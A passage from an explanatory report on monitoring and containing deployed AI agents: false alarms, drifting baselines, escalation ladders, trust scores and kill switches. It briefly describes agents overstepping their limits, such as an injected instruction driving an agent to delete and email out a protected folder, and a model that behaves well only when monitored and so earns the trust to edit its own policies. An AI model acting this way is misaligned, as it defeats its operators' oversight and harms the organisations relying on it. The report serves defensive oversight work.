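False alarms multiply with the number of agents. A one-sided CUSUM with the usual settings gives a false alarm every 930 observations on average. If an operator scores one agent every hour, that is one false alarm in about 39 days, which hardly anyone would mind. With 1,000 agents, it is:

1,000 × 24 / 930 ≈ 26 false alarms a day

Checking these alarms at 20 minutes each would take one person more than a full working day. If the operator ran a separate CUSUM on each of five independent signals, there would be about 129 alarms a day.

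Reducing false alarms to one a day across the fleet means allowing each agent only one every 24,000 hours, or 2.7 years. That takes a CUSUM limit of about 8.2. Much as for the invoice agent, the higher limit lengthens the delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from about 10 observations to 17, which here means 17 hours. This is a fairly good trade-off when a problem develops over days, but a poor one when an agent can do its damage in an hour.

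Some days could also bring far more alarms than the daily average, since a database outage or a new model version could set off hundreds at once. Grouping alarms that start together would give staff one case to check and help them find the shared cause.

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), an outside summary of a conference talk by two members of Salesforce's security team, describes a larger deployment. The company's agent platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents, and its anomaly model produces fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation. To keep the number low, the team combines deviations for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, and tunes the detector towards a chosen volume of alerts. It expects extra noise during an agent's first 14 days. The low alert count shows that the workload is manageable, but without a count of missed events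 it is weak evidence that the thresholds are set well.

### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a rare breakdown of alarms about AI agents. Its detector uses AI models to read the requests, tool calls and results in a session. Although this is not a purely statistical anomaly score, it also produces many false alarms. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a fixed snapshot of internal data. They confirmed 21 (3.4%) as real detections and 561 (92%) as authorised engineering and security work. Another two were candidate detections, and 26 needed more context.

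Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake concluded that neither the mechanics of an action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. The real cases differed from the authorised ones in who had set the objective, whether the activity stayed within its authorised limits, and whether it had consequences. The company now wants the detector to gather this evidence before it escalates a case.

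If such context had removed nine in ten of the authorised sessions, the 21 real detections would have been among about 77 clear-cut cases instead of 582. Given Snowflake's findings, raising the threshold on the model's confidence would probably not have had the same effect. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the detector missed, and Snowflake warns against treating the results as a measure of accuracy in production.

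In a second post, Snowflake describes testing a two-stage version on about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The detector first found risky activity by every one of these staff, then issued no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. Among about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had shut down a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network scanning.

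Context can also hide harm. If one of the staff attackers had used an agent to steal data, the same authorisation might have suppressed the alert. The detector therefore needs details of what a person is allowed to do, not just their job.

Security teams had already run into the same problem with people and ordinary software. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attributed most of their false positives to real events with a legitimate explanation. This fits the 49% that Yang and colleagues measured.

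### What too many alarms do to people

*Alarm fatigue* means that people respond more slowly, or stop responding, when they hear too many alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of industrial plants, which he took to suggest that most operators would completely lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of later research, still names low base rates as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

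Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports on 551 hours of video from a children's hospital, in which 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) required action. Nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

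The effect of alarm volume on response speed depends on how severe the alarm is. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, they took less than a second longer to confirm the severe alarms, but about 21 seconds longer for the others. The study can't separate fatigue from the heavier workload of busy hours, but it suggests that staff can keep responding quickly to serious alarms if they can recognise them at once. An AI operator could make this possible by using a distinct alarm for the few scores that call for immediate action.

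Poorly chosen limits can cause many of the unnecessary alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 babies in a Kenyan newborn ward. The default upper limit for blood oxygen was 96%, which was also the median reading, and about half of all readings fell outside the limits. Staff were supposed to switch off the upper limit for babies not receiving extra oxygen, but did not do so consistently.

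In the same data, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Masabo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay before the alarm cut the number of alarms by 70%. A delay works well for agent signals such as running time or error rate, but it is dangerous for payments, which can go through in much less than 15 seconds.

### Raising thresholds to fit the staff

Lee and colleagues warn that a team with more alarms than it can check may be forced to raise the threshold until it can keep up, and then ignore real attacks. An attacker could cause this overload deliberately.

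In the example with three responses, the best threshold for pausing an agent was 2.5, which gave about 620 false alarms a day. If staff could check only 40 alarms a day, they would need a threshold of about 3.4. The company would then save about $117,000 a day on unnecessary pauses but lose about $340,000 more a day to harmful sessions, because it would catch 3.5 of them instead of 6.9. More staff, or a second automatic check before anyone reviews an alarm, would probably be cheaper. Without either, the higher threshold may still be right, because each pause costs much more than $200 when agents wait hours for review.

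Changes made under pressure also tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule gives too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. Any attacker who could choose a filename could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name.

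These were exclusions in written rules rather than score thresholds, but the incentives are similar. A noisy alarm bothers someone right away, but nobody is assigned to check whether an earlier fix still makes sense. One remedy is to give every raised threshold a written reason and an expiry date, after which it returns to its old value unless someone renews it.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) propose ranking alerts by risk instead of using a fixed threshold. Analysts start with the highest-risk alert and work down until they run out of time. The ranking depends on an alert's severity and rarity, whether it recurs at regular intervals, and the number and variety of other alerts on the same machine or account around the same time. On eight sets of alerts, a combination of these factors reached an average AUROC of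 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

Ranking alarms makes good use of limited staff. If analysts chose 40 of the 1,009 daily alarms in the base-rate example at random, they would find a true one only about every two and a half days. But a ranked list still has a threshold, which is wherever the analysts stop, and on a busy day they may stop before reaching a serious case. Automatic responses also need a fixed threshold, because they have to start before the day's list is complete.

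### Testing a threshold before use

The safest first test is a *replay*, in which the operator runs the scoring software on stored logs and counts the alarms at several thresholds. Snowflake fixed the data, prompts, models and policy settings for each run, so the results of different runs can be compared. As with a baseline, the final count should come from days that were not used to choose the threshold.

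A replay needs a lot of data to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. If n harmless sessions produce no alarms, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless sessions with no alarms. The company with 100,000 sessions a day can collect that many in less than a day, but the invoice agent would need 60 days.

Stored logs usually contain too few known incidents to measure missed events, so operators can plant some. The invoice company might send its agent forged invoices that name a bank account the company controls, and count how many raise an alarm. If 19 out of 20 do, the detection rate is 95%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. Planted events also cover only the attacks testers have thought of. Salesforce's team plans to let its system contain agents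 automatically only after colleagues have attacked it in a controlled environment. If the staff don't know which events are planted, the test will also show whether they still respond to alarms. The company must then keep the planted events out of the baseline.

The last test before use is *shadow mode*, in which the system scores live work and records what it would have done but takes no action. This shows how many alarms the staff would face each day and which legitimate jobs the controls would interrupt. Finding missed events is harder. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Snowflake instead had three AI models review every session in its trial, including those the detector had classified as harmless, and sent the sessions they disagreed on to people.

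Shadow mode can't show how an agent or its users would react to a real pause, and doesn't prevent harm while it runs. An operator can limit both problems by switching on the least disruptive responses first, such as short holds, while the thresholds for pauses and shutdowns are still being tested.

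## What happens when the baseline itself moves?

A threshold that worked on last month's logs will keep working only while the system behaves as it did then. The company with the invoice agent will rewrite the agent's instructions, give it new tools and take on suppliers with longer invoices, and December may be busier than June. These legitimate changes will set off alarms if the baseline stays the same, but each time the company updates the baseline, it risks recording an unnoticed fault as normal.

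Model providers also make some changes without notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that a provider can change its safety filters, hidden instructions or request routing between models without changing the model itself. The nine providers they examined all offered dated version names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Requesting a dated version helps, but it may not protect a customer from changes to filters or routing.

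### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

*Concept drift* is a change in the process that generates data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens at one moment, from slower kinds. In incremental drift, behaviour changes smoothly. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour alternate for a while, as when a provider sends 5% of requests to a new model, then 20%, then all of them. In reoccurring drift, an old pattern returns, often with the seasons.

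Sudden changes are the easiest to detect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for them at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers use a hosted model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it. They counted a difference as a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference for that endpoint and also above a fixed minimum.

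The study found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have had little effect on behaviour.

A simple anomaly score can still miss a sudden change. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92 on one pseudo-scientific prompt in October 2025, with an average of 33 and a standard deviation of 31. Two weeks later, with no new version announced, every score was between 70 and 75. The new average of 71 is only 1.2 of the earlier standard deviations above the earlier average. The drop in the standard deviation from 31 to 2 is much stronger evidence of a change.

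Even a dated version name may not guarantee stable results. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on how AI evaluators shape an agent's preferences, using the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured effect fell from 1.18 to exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, though a fault in the experiment could also have produced the zeros.

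Slow changes are harder to find. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first signs of a new pattern are easy to mistake for random noise, and that a change made of many small steps is noticeable only over a longer period. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

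That is a rise of only about 4% a week, so a baseline renewed every week would have shown very little at any one time. The rise was also smooth across model releases, so no single release explains it. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent with more ambitious work and that the product improved. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. None of these causes is a fault, but a fault could grow at the same pace. (The median onset of 73 interactions given in *Agent Drift* (2026) comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence of how fast deployed agents drift.)

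Recurring changes need their own baselines. If the invoice agent is always busy at the end of the month, the company should compare each month-end with earlier ones, although it will have only 12 month-ends a year to compare. Returning to an older model version is also a recurring change, so the company should keep that version's baseline in case it switches back.

Hinder and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the response to the same inputs, and either can be fast or slow. If the invoice agent makes more tool calls, the invoices may have become more complicated, or the agent may be handling the same invoices differently. The company can find out by running the same 50 old invoices through a sandboxed copy of the agent every week. Chauvin and colleagues similarly repeat a fixed prompt, and doing so hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However,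 only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large model marketplace returned the probabilities this method requires.

### How far a self-updating baseline lags behind

A *rolling baseline* updates itself as new data arrives. One common rule is an EWMA, which moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards each new value:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (today's value − old baseline)

Suppose behaviour shifts by r standard deviations every day, and let g be today's gap between behaviour and the baseline. The update removes a × g of the gap, and by tomorrow behaviour has moved another r away:

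tomorrow's gap = (1 − a) × g + r

The gap stops growing when tomorrow's gap equals today's. Setting g = (1 − a) × g + r gives:

g = r / a

With a = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the gap settles at 2 standard deviations, so it never reaches an alarm threshold of 3. The table compares the rolling baseline with a *frozen baseline*, which never changes. Its values are in standard deviations and leave out random variation. The rolling baseline is shown before each day's update.

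| Day | Total change in behaviour | Rolling baseline | Gap from rolling baseline | Gap from frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0, alarm |
| 60 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 6.0, alarm |
| 90 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0, alarm |

After 60 days, behaviour has moved by 6 standard deviations, but the gap from the rolling baseline is still below 2. The gap from the frozen baseline reaches the alarm threshold of 3 on day 30. With a = 0.05, only a drift faster than 0.15 standard deviations a day would ever push the rolling gap past 3. With a slower baseline, a = 0.02, the gap would reach 3 on day 46, but the baseline would take longer to adjust to legitimate changes.

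The same result follows from the average age of the data, which *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives as 1/a for an EWMA, or 20 days here. The baseline therefore describes the system as it was about 20 days ago, and at 0.1 a day the system has drifted by 2 since then. For a simple average of the last m days, the lag is (m + 1)/2, so a 39-day window has the same lag.

A 7-day window lags by only four days, so the gap exceeds 3 standard deviations only if behaviour drifts by more than 0.75 standard deviations a day. AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The weekly windows avoid many unnecessary alarms, but they leave the agents that change most with the weakest protection against slow drift.

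In practice, scores also vary from day to day, so with a fixed standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2 would still push about one day in six over the threshold. But if the rolling baseline also recalculates the standard deviation, the drift will increase it. In the 39-day window, a trend of 0.1 a day raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The gap of 2 then scores only 1.3, and about one day in 170 crosses the threshold. NHS England's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital staff, recommends instead estimating the variation from the changes between successive points, which a slow trend barely affects.

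A CUSUM would also help, because a gap of 2 every day soon adds up. With the usual settings and no random variation, it would raise an alarm on day 18. But it takes much longer to detect slow drift. If the drift is 0.01 standard deviations a day, the gap settles at 0.2, and the CUSUM would take roughly 200 days on average to raise an alarm.

NIST's statistics handbook says this kind of smoothing is not very good when there is a trend. Forecasters often fix the problem by estimating the trend as well, but that would be a mistake here because a baseline that followed the trend perfectly would leave no gap to detect. An operator who does estimate the trend should monitor it as a separate signal, with an alarm when it stays above zero for weeks.

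### How a frozen baseline goes wrong

Freezing the baseline solves the lag, but AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. The daily average normally varies by only about 0.13 tool calls. If the company deliberately introduced the double supplier check, which raises that average from 12 calls to 15, every day would score 22, and staff would soon learn to ignore the scores.

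The frozen baseline can also hide new faults. If the agent later stopped making the second check, its average would return to 12 and its score to zero, so the company would get no alarm when it needed one.

An NHS England guide demonstrates a similar effect with dice. Fifteen ordinary rolls represent the success of an old treatment. The guide then adds 20 to each of 12 more rolls to represent a better treatment, and finishes with three values between 14 and 16 to represent a decline. Compared with the original limits, all 15 later values look like improvements, which hides the decline. But if a manager recalculates the limits after only four of the improved values, the new limits are too narrow, and three ordinary later values look unusual.

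### Combining fixed and moving references

The simplest remedy is to keep a frozen baseline, or *anchor*, beside the rolling one. The rolling baseline detects sudden changes in behaviour, while the anchor shows how far behaviour has moved in total. In the drift example, the anchor would raise an alarm on day 30. The drawback is a second set of alarms, many caused by legitimate growth. Since slow drift usually leaves time to investigate, these alarms could go to a weekly review instead of pausing the agent.

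The company can also limit how far the rolling baseline may move without a review. With a limit of 1 standard deviation, the baseline in the example would stop moving on day 24. If nobody responded, the gap would keep growing and reach 3 standard deviations on day 40. With a tighter limit, the company would find drift sooner but need more reviews, especially if its business is growing.

Another common safeguard is to exclude flagged periods from updates, so that a known fault doesn't become normal. This doesn't help with drift that never raises an alarm. It can also prevent the baseline from ever adjusting to a legitimate sudden change, because all the new data will be flagged. And if the company excludes every task more than 2 standard deviations from the average, the first update alone will shrink the standard deviation by 12% and raise the share of normal tasks beyond the limit from 4.6%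 to about 7.9%. It would be better to set flagged data aside until someone has checked it, and then exclude only confirmed faults. This takes staff time, and a backlog would leave the baseline out of date.

Some limits should stay fixed. The company might cap total payments at $200,000 a day and forbid access to personnel files, whatever the agent did last month. Baseline drift doesn't affect these limits, but the payment cap has to be high enough for busy days, so a small theft could stay well below it. People can also deliberately influence adaptive detectors, which is another reason to keep some limits and references fixed.

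### Approving a new baseline

A legitimate change eventually requires a new baseline, and someone should have to approve that baseline. NHS England suggests recalculating limits only if three conditions hold: the shift is statistically significant, a real change in the process explains it, and it has lasted for enough observations. The second condition is the most useful for AI agents. If tool calls rise and nobody can say why, the rise should remain an open question and the baseline should stay the same.

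*Anomaly Detection Baseline*, a design guide for agent systems, recommends setting a new baseline whenever an agent's specification changes and keeping the old ones as an audit trail. The record should include who approved the change, the reason, the new configuration, and how far the new baseline is from both the previous one and the first one. Without the distance from the first baseline, twelve small monthly changes could each look reasonable and add up to a large one unnoticed.

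The main drawback of approval is the labour it requires. An operator with 1,000 agents and monthly updates would face nearly 50 approvals every working day, and reviewers would probably start approving them without much thought. The operator could let small updates through automatically and require approval only when the baseline's total movement exceeds a limit. Wang and colleagues propose automating part of the decision. Their MI9 framework adopts a new baseline only if the agent has declared a new goal and behaves consistently with it. MI9 also checks for manipulation of the goals themselves. Wang and colleagues tested the framework only on synthetic records.

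Before replacing a model, the company can run the old and new versions in parallel on the same invoices, with the new one in a sandbox. A week would provide 3,500 pairs of tasks and a first baseline for the new model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update that fails set safety and performance standards until someone has reviewed it. Running both versions roughly doubles the cost of the model for that week. If the provider has already replaced the old version, the company can't run them in parallel and has only its old logs for comparison.

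Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends starting such comparisons with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much difference noise alone produces. Kaplan also trained two small models on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although some individual traits clearly did.

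One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on and 75% of its training advice harmful, its answers still looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. The change became visible only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as that share grew. Operators should therefore compare each signal separately and test every setting they may later use. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and tested answers to questions, so ordinary updates to agents may have different effects.

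### A system that was faulty from the first day

None of these comparisons with past behaviour will reveal a fault that was already present when the company recorded its first baseline. Suppose a healthy invoice agent would make about one duplicate payment a day, but this one has made ten a day since its release. Its baseline is then ten a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. If duplicates rise to 19 a day, the score is 2.9, just below the threshold. If the company fixes the fault and duplicates fall to zero, the score is −3.2, which triggers an alarm.

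A frozen anchor would preserve this bad baseline, and a rolling baseline would keep renewing it. *Anomaly Detection Baseline* gives the same warning about baselines recorded during poor performance. In a similar example from NHS England, a hospital could expect up to 120 complaints a month. That was within the limits of normal variation, but managers still had to ask whether it was acceptable. A baseline recorded during unusually good performance causes the opposite problem, because ordinary variation will then raise alarms.

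The company therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent's history. It could use the error rate of the staff who previously processed invoices, the supplier contracts, or an independent audit. If 2% of the agent's tasks are faulty, a careful check of 150 random tasks has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty task. If only one task in 5,000 is faulty, the same chance would require about 15,000 checks, more than all the tasks in the four-week baseline. Audits are practical for finding common faults, but fixed limits and supplier complaints are more likely to reveal rare ones.

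## What should happen automatically when the score stays high?

Because cheap responses need less evidence than disruptive ones, the invoice company can arrange them as a ladder that starts with more detailed logs and ends with a full stop. (The MI9 framework has four such levels.)

### A ladder for the invoice agent

Suppose the company updates a CUSUM, a running sum of the agent's anomaly scores, after every task with the usual allowance of 0.5, and tightens the controls each time the sum passes another limit. The false-alarm figures below use the approximation that Bourazas gives. They are calculated for independent, normally distributed scores, so the company should expect more false alarms in practice.

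| Control | Starts when the sum reaches | One false alarm about every | Cost of a mistake | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | 5 | 2 days | Storage, and more private data in the logs | The sum stays below 2 for 30 tasks |
| Human approval for large payments and new bank details | 7 | 2 weeks | Perhaps two hours of staff time a day | The same, and staff have refused no request |
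| Loss of the payment tool | 9 | 3 or 4 months | Late payments | A person finds and fixes the cause |
| Simulated operation | 11 | 2 years | Staff must release or redo the day's work | A person checks 60 simulated tasks |
| Full stop | 13 | 16 years | Half-finished tasks, and staff take over every invoice | Two people agree, and the agent restarts in simulated operation |

In simulated operation, the agent still reads real emails and purchase orders, but its payment and email tools only record what it asks for. The company can then see what the agent would have done, at no risk to its money.

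If the agent's scores rise by one standard deviation and stay there, the sum reaches 5 after about 10 tasks and each further limit after another 4. The full stop comes after about 26 tasks, or an hour and a quarter. Each higher limit makes false alarms about seven times rarer and adds only 12 minutes of delay, which is worthwhile unless the agent can do serious damage in that time.

A control can also change the behaviour that the score measures. Suppose the agent loses its payment tool and retries each refused payment three times. Its average rises from 12 calls to 15, which is one standard deviation, so the sum keeps rising even if the original fault has gone. The sum would go from 9 to 13 in about eight tasks, and the company would shut down an agent whose only remaining unusual behaviour was its response to the control. Each level of the ladder therefore needs its own baseline, which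 the company can record by applying that level's controls to a healthy agent in a sandbox.

*SafeHarness* (2026), a research design for agent security, gives a worked example of tightening controls by one level. An attacker's instruction led the agent to try to delete a protected folder, copy its contents and email them out. After the system refused these calls, its monitoring score reached 0.33, above the limit of 0.30. The system then moved the agent to a stricter level, saved a rollback point and refused even a command to list the folder's contents.

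### When to relax a control

The ladder uses hysteresis, meaning that controls end under different conditions from those that start them. Without it, an approval rule would switch on and off whenever the sum hovered near its limit, so it would stop some risky payments and let others through. The extra logging, for example, starts at 5 and ends only after the sum has stayed below 2 for 30 tasks. A healthy agent's sum is below 2 more than 90% of the time and rises above it about once in 40 tasks, so the agent can usually meet the condition within a few hours. If the shift of one standard deviation persisted, the chance of 30 such tasks in a row would be less than 1%. Requiring 100 tasks would be safer, but it would typically keep a healthy agent restricted for about a day.

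A *cool-down* is the minimum time a control stays in force, even if the score falls. It helps with intermittent problems, such as a malicious email that arrives every morning. With a one-day cool-down, the approval rule would still be in force when the next email arrived. The company could double the cool-down if the same agent crosses the same limit again within a week.

Low scores are a poor reason to lift the stricter controls. An agent without a payment tool can't show whether it would misuse one, and a stopped agent produces no observations. The lower half of the table therefore relies on people to decide when to lift those controls.

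In the software circuit breaker that Fowler describes, these conditions have names taken from electrical circuits. The breaker is *closed* while calls go through, *open* once it has tripped, and *half-open* while it waits for the result of a trial call.

For an agent, the half-open state has to last much longer than one call. If a fault affects one task in 20, the chance of missing it is 95% after one trial task and about 5% after 60, which is why the table lists 60 simulated tasks. The company should include a few forged invoices in the trial, since ordinary work may never trigger the fault.

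### Events that should not wait

An escalation ladder that depends on persistently high scores responds slowly to a single disaster. If the company caps each score at 3 to stop one odd task from dominating the sum, each task can add at most 2.5. With the sum starting at zero, the agent would keep its payment tool until its fourth extreme task in a row, and by then it could have emptied an account.

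Some events should therefore trigger a pause at once, without waiting to see whether the score stays high. Good candidates are actions that are hard to undo and have almost no legitimate use in the job. For the invoice agent, these might include reading the company's password store, trying to switch off logging, or changing a supplier's bank details and paying the new account in the same task. Under the cost rule, with $100,000 at stake, a $200 pause is justified if at least one in 500 such events is harmful.

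However, outsiders may learn to trigger these rules. Someone who wanted to disrupt the company could send invoices with hidden instructions to read the password store, and each one that worked would pause the agent. They would gain much less if the rule paused only the affected task and set the email aside for review. If the attempts continue, the company can pause the whole agent.

### Microsoft's trust scores

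The most detailed public example of a ladder is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, free software packages released in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit checks every action of an agent against written policies, usually in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Unlike a high anomaly score, a high trust score is good.

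The score determines which of four "rings" the agent belongs to, an idea borrowed from the privilege levels of computer processors. A follow-up post by the Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives the cut-offs:

| Ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Use the full system and change policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
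| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned job |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, inside a sandbox |

New agents start in ring 3 and earn promotion to more privileged rings. Each ring also limits running time, memory, processor use and the rate of requests. The system refuses any action that requires a more privileged ring than the agent's own.

An agent's trust score also falls over time without positive signals, so a reliable agent gradually becomes untrusted if it goes silent. This makes some sense, because its model or surroundings may have changed. But if the score fell by 10 points a day, an agent that prepares quarterly accounts could finish one quarter at 800 and start the next below 400, with read-only access on the day it was needed. For agents like this, it would be better to reduce trust after a known change than after a period of silence.

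When more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit also automatically restricts the agent until the rate recovers. Software engineers use the same scheme, called an error budget, for websites that must be available a set percentage of the time.

How well this rule works depends on how many actions it counts. Over 100 actions, an agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% would exceed the limit about 9% of the time by chance, while an agent with a true rate of 2% would stay within it about 40% of the time. Over the invoice agent's 6,000 daily calls, chance would hardly matter, but the agent could violate policy 60 times a day without triggering the rule. The rule also counts a badly formatted email the same as a payment to a thief. The budget is a reasonable way to find an agent that has become less reliable, but severe events need separate rules that take effect immediately.

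Neither post gives evidence for the cut-offs of 900, 700 and 400, which are round numbers that each organisation can change in the toolkit. The announcement describes five tiers of trust and the follow-up describes four rings, but neither explains how the two fit together. To justify a cut-off of 700, someone would have to show that agents above it cause fewer incidents than agents below it. If agents in ring 2 caused one incident in 10,000 tasks and agents in ring 1 caused half as many, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 470,000 tasks in each ring. A single invoice agent would need more than two years to complete that many tasks.

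The promotions seem harder to defend than the exact numbers. An agent in ring 3 can only read, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it will handle payments. An agent that scores 900 is allowed to change the policies that restrain it, but a model that behaves well when it detects monitoring could also reach 900. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) avoids this by having a person set a ceiling on an agent's authority. Evidence can reduce or restore that authority, but never raise it above the ceiling. The invoice agent has no reason to edit policies, so its ceiling should rule that out at any score.

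Microsoft's toolkit can respond more mildly than by changing an agent's ring. Siddique (2026) explains in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* that an agent can declare its planned actions in advance. If it then tries something else, the toolkit can log the action, let it proceed while lowering the agent's trust score and sending an alert, or deny it. The toolkit can also slow an agent down as its spending approaches a budget, and suspend all agents once spending exceeds a limit. The post describes its sample policies as illustrations, not configurations ready for real use.

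### Automatic action or a human decision?

Companies that sell such controls disagree about how much to automate. The system in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* flags an agent for behaviour such as leaking personal data, but the agent is quarantined only if a person reviews its history and decides to do so. Okta, which sells identity management, also leaves the decision to people and states that anomalous behaviour never triggers its kill switch. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes another manual switch, but also a product from Trust3 AI that can activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

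AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* takes the opposite view from MuleSoft and lists manual quarantine as a mistake, because the agent may keep operating for hours while it waits for someone to respond. In AWS's design, an alarm above a set severity starts a fixed sequence:

1. Software saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
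2. It revokes the agent's credentials by attaching a rule that denies every request.
3. It notifies the systems that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe fallback.

The snapshot comes first so that investigators don't lose evidence, but this order also gives the agent a little more time to act. That matters if a payment takes one second and the snapshot takes thirty. For severe events, an operator might prefer to freeze the agent's program before taking the snapshot. AWS warns against stopping the program without revoking its credentials, since anyone could restart it with the same permissions.

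The two designs also cut different connections. MuleSoft's quarantine blocks the agent from its model, but only where the company has installed the blocking policy. The agent then can't plan anything new, though a command it scheduled earlier might still run with valid credentials. AWS's sequence removes the agent's access to the company's resources but not to its model. A careful operator would cut both connections. Okta's shutdown procedure prevents an agent from obtaining new access tokens, but tokens it already holds may still work until they expire.

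The main argument for automation is speed, which can be usefully measured by *time to contain*, a metric Dehghantanha proposes for agent security. Suppose the invoice agent's CUSUM takes 10 tasks to detect a fault and a reviewer takes four hours to respond. The agent completes about 83 more tasks in those four hours, so nearly 90% of the damage happens after the alarm. But if a slow fault has gone unnoticed for three weeks, saving four hours makes little difference.

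People are better than automatic controls at recognising an alarm that is correct but harmless, and the Snowflake review suggests that most alarms are of this kind. People can also consider what a shutdown would interrupt. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services, and that it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief has the authority to do it. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga argues that the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

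How easily the operator can undo an action seems a better guide to whether to automate it than how drastic it sounds. MuleSoft stresses that its customers can reverse a mistaken quarantine in seconds, which is a good reason to let the software impose the quarantine first and have a person review it afterwards. If a false alarm took away the invoice agent's payment tool for four hours, 83 payments would go out late, and most suppliers would never notice. But mistakenly stopping an agent that dispatches ambulances could do more harm than the fault the stop was meant to prevent.

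For the invoice agent, the company could automate every step up to removing the payment tool, as well as the immediate pause for severe events. A person would confirm a full stop if the agent were already in simulated operation, where it can do little harm while the person decides. Restoring an agent's permissions is rarely urgent, so people can usually make that decision. AWS recommends that several people authorise it.

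Approval steps also need a rule for requests that aren't answered in time. In sample code from mosiddi, deleting a record requires approval from two people, and the request expires after 30 minutes. The company should treat an expired request as a refusal, or the agent's riskiest payments will go through whenever the approvers are away.

### Work caught in the middle

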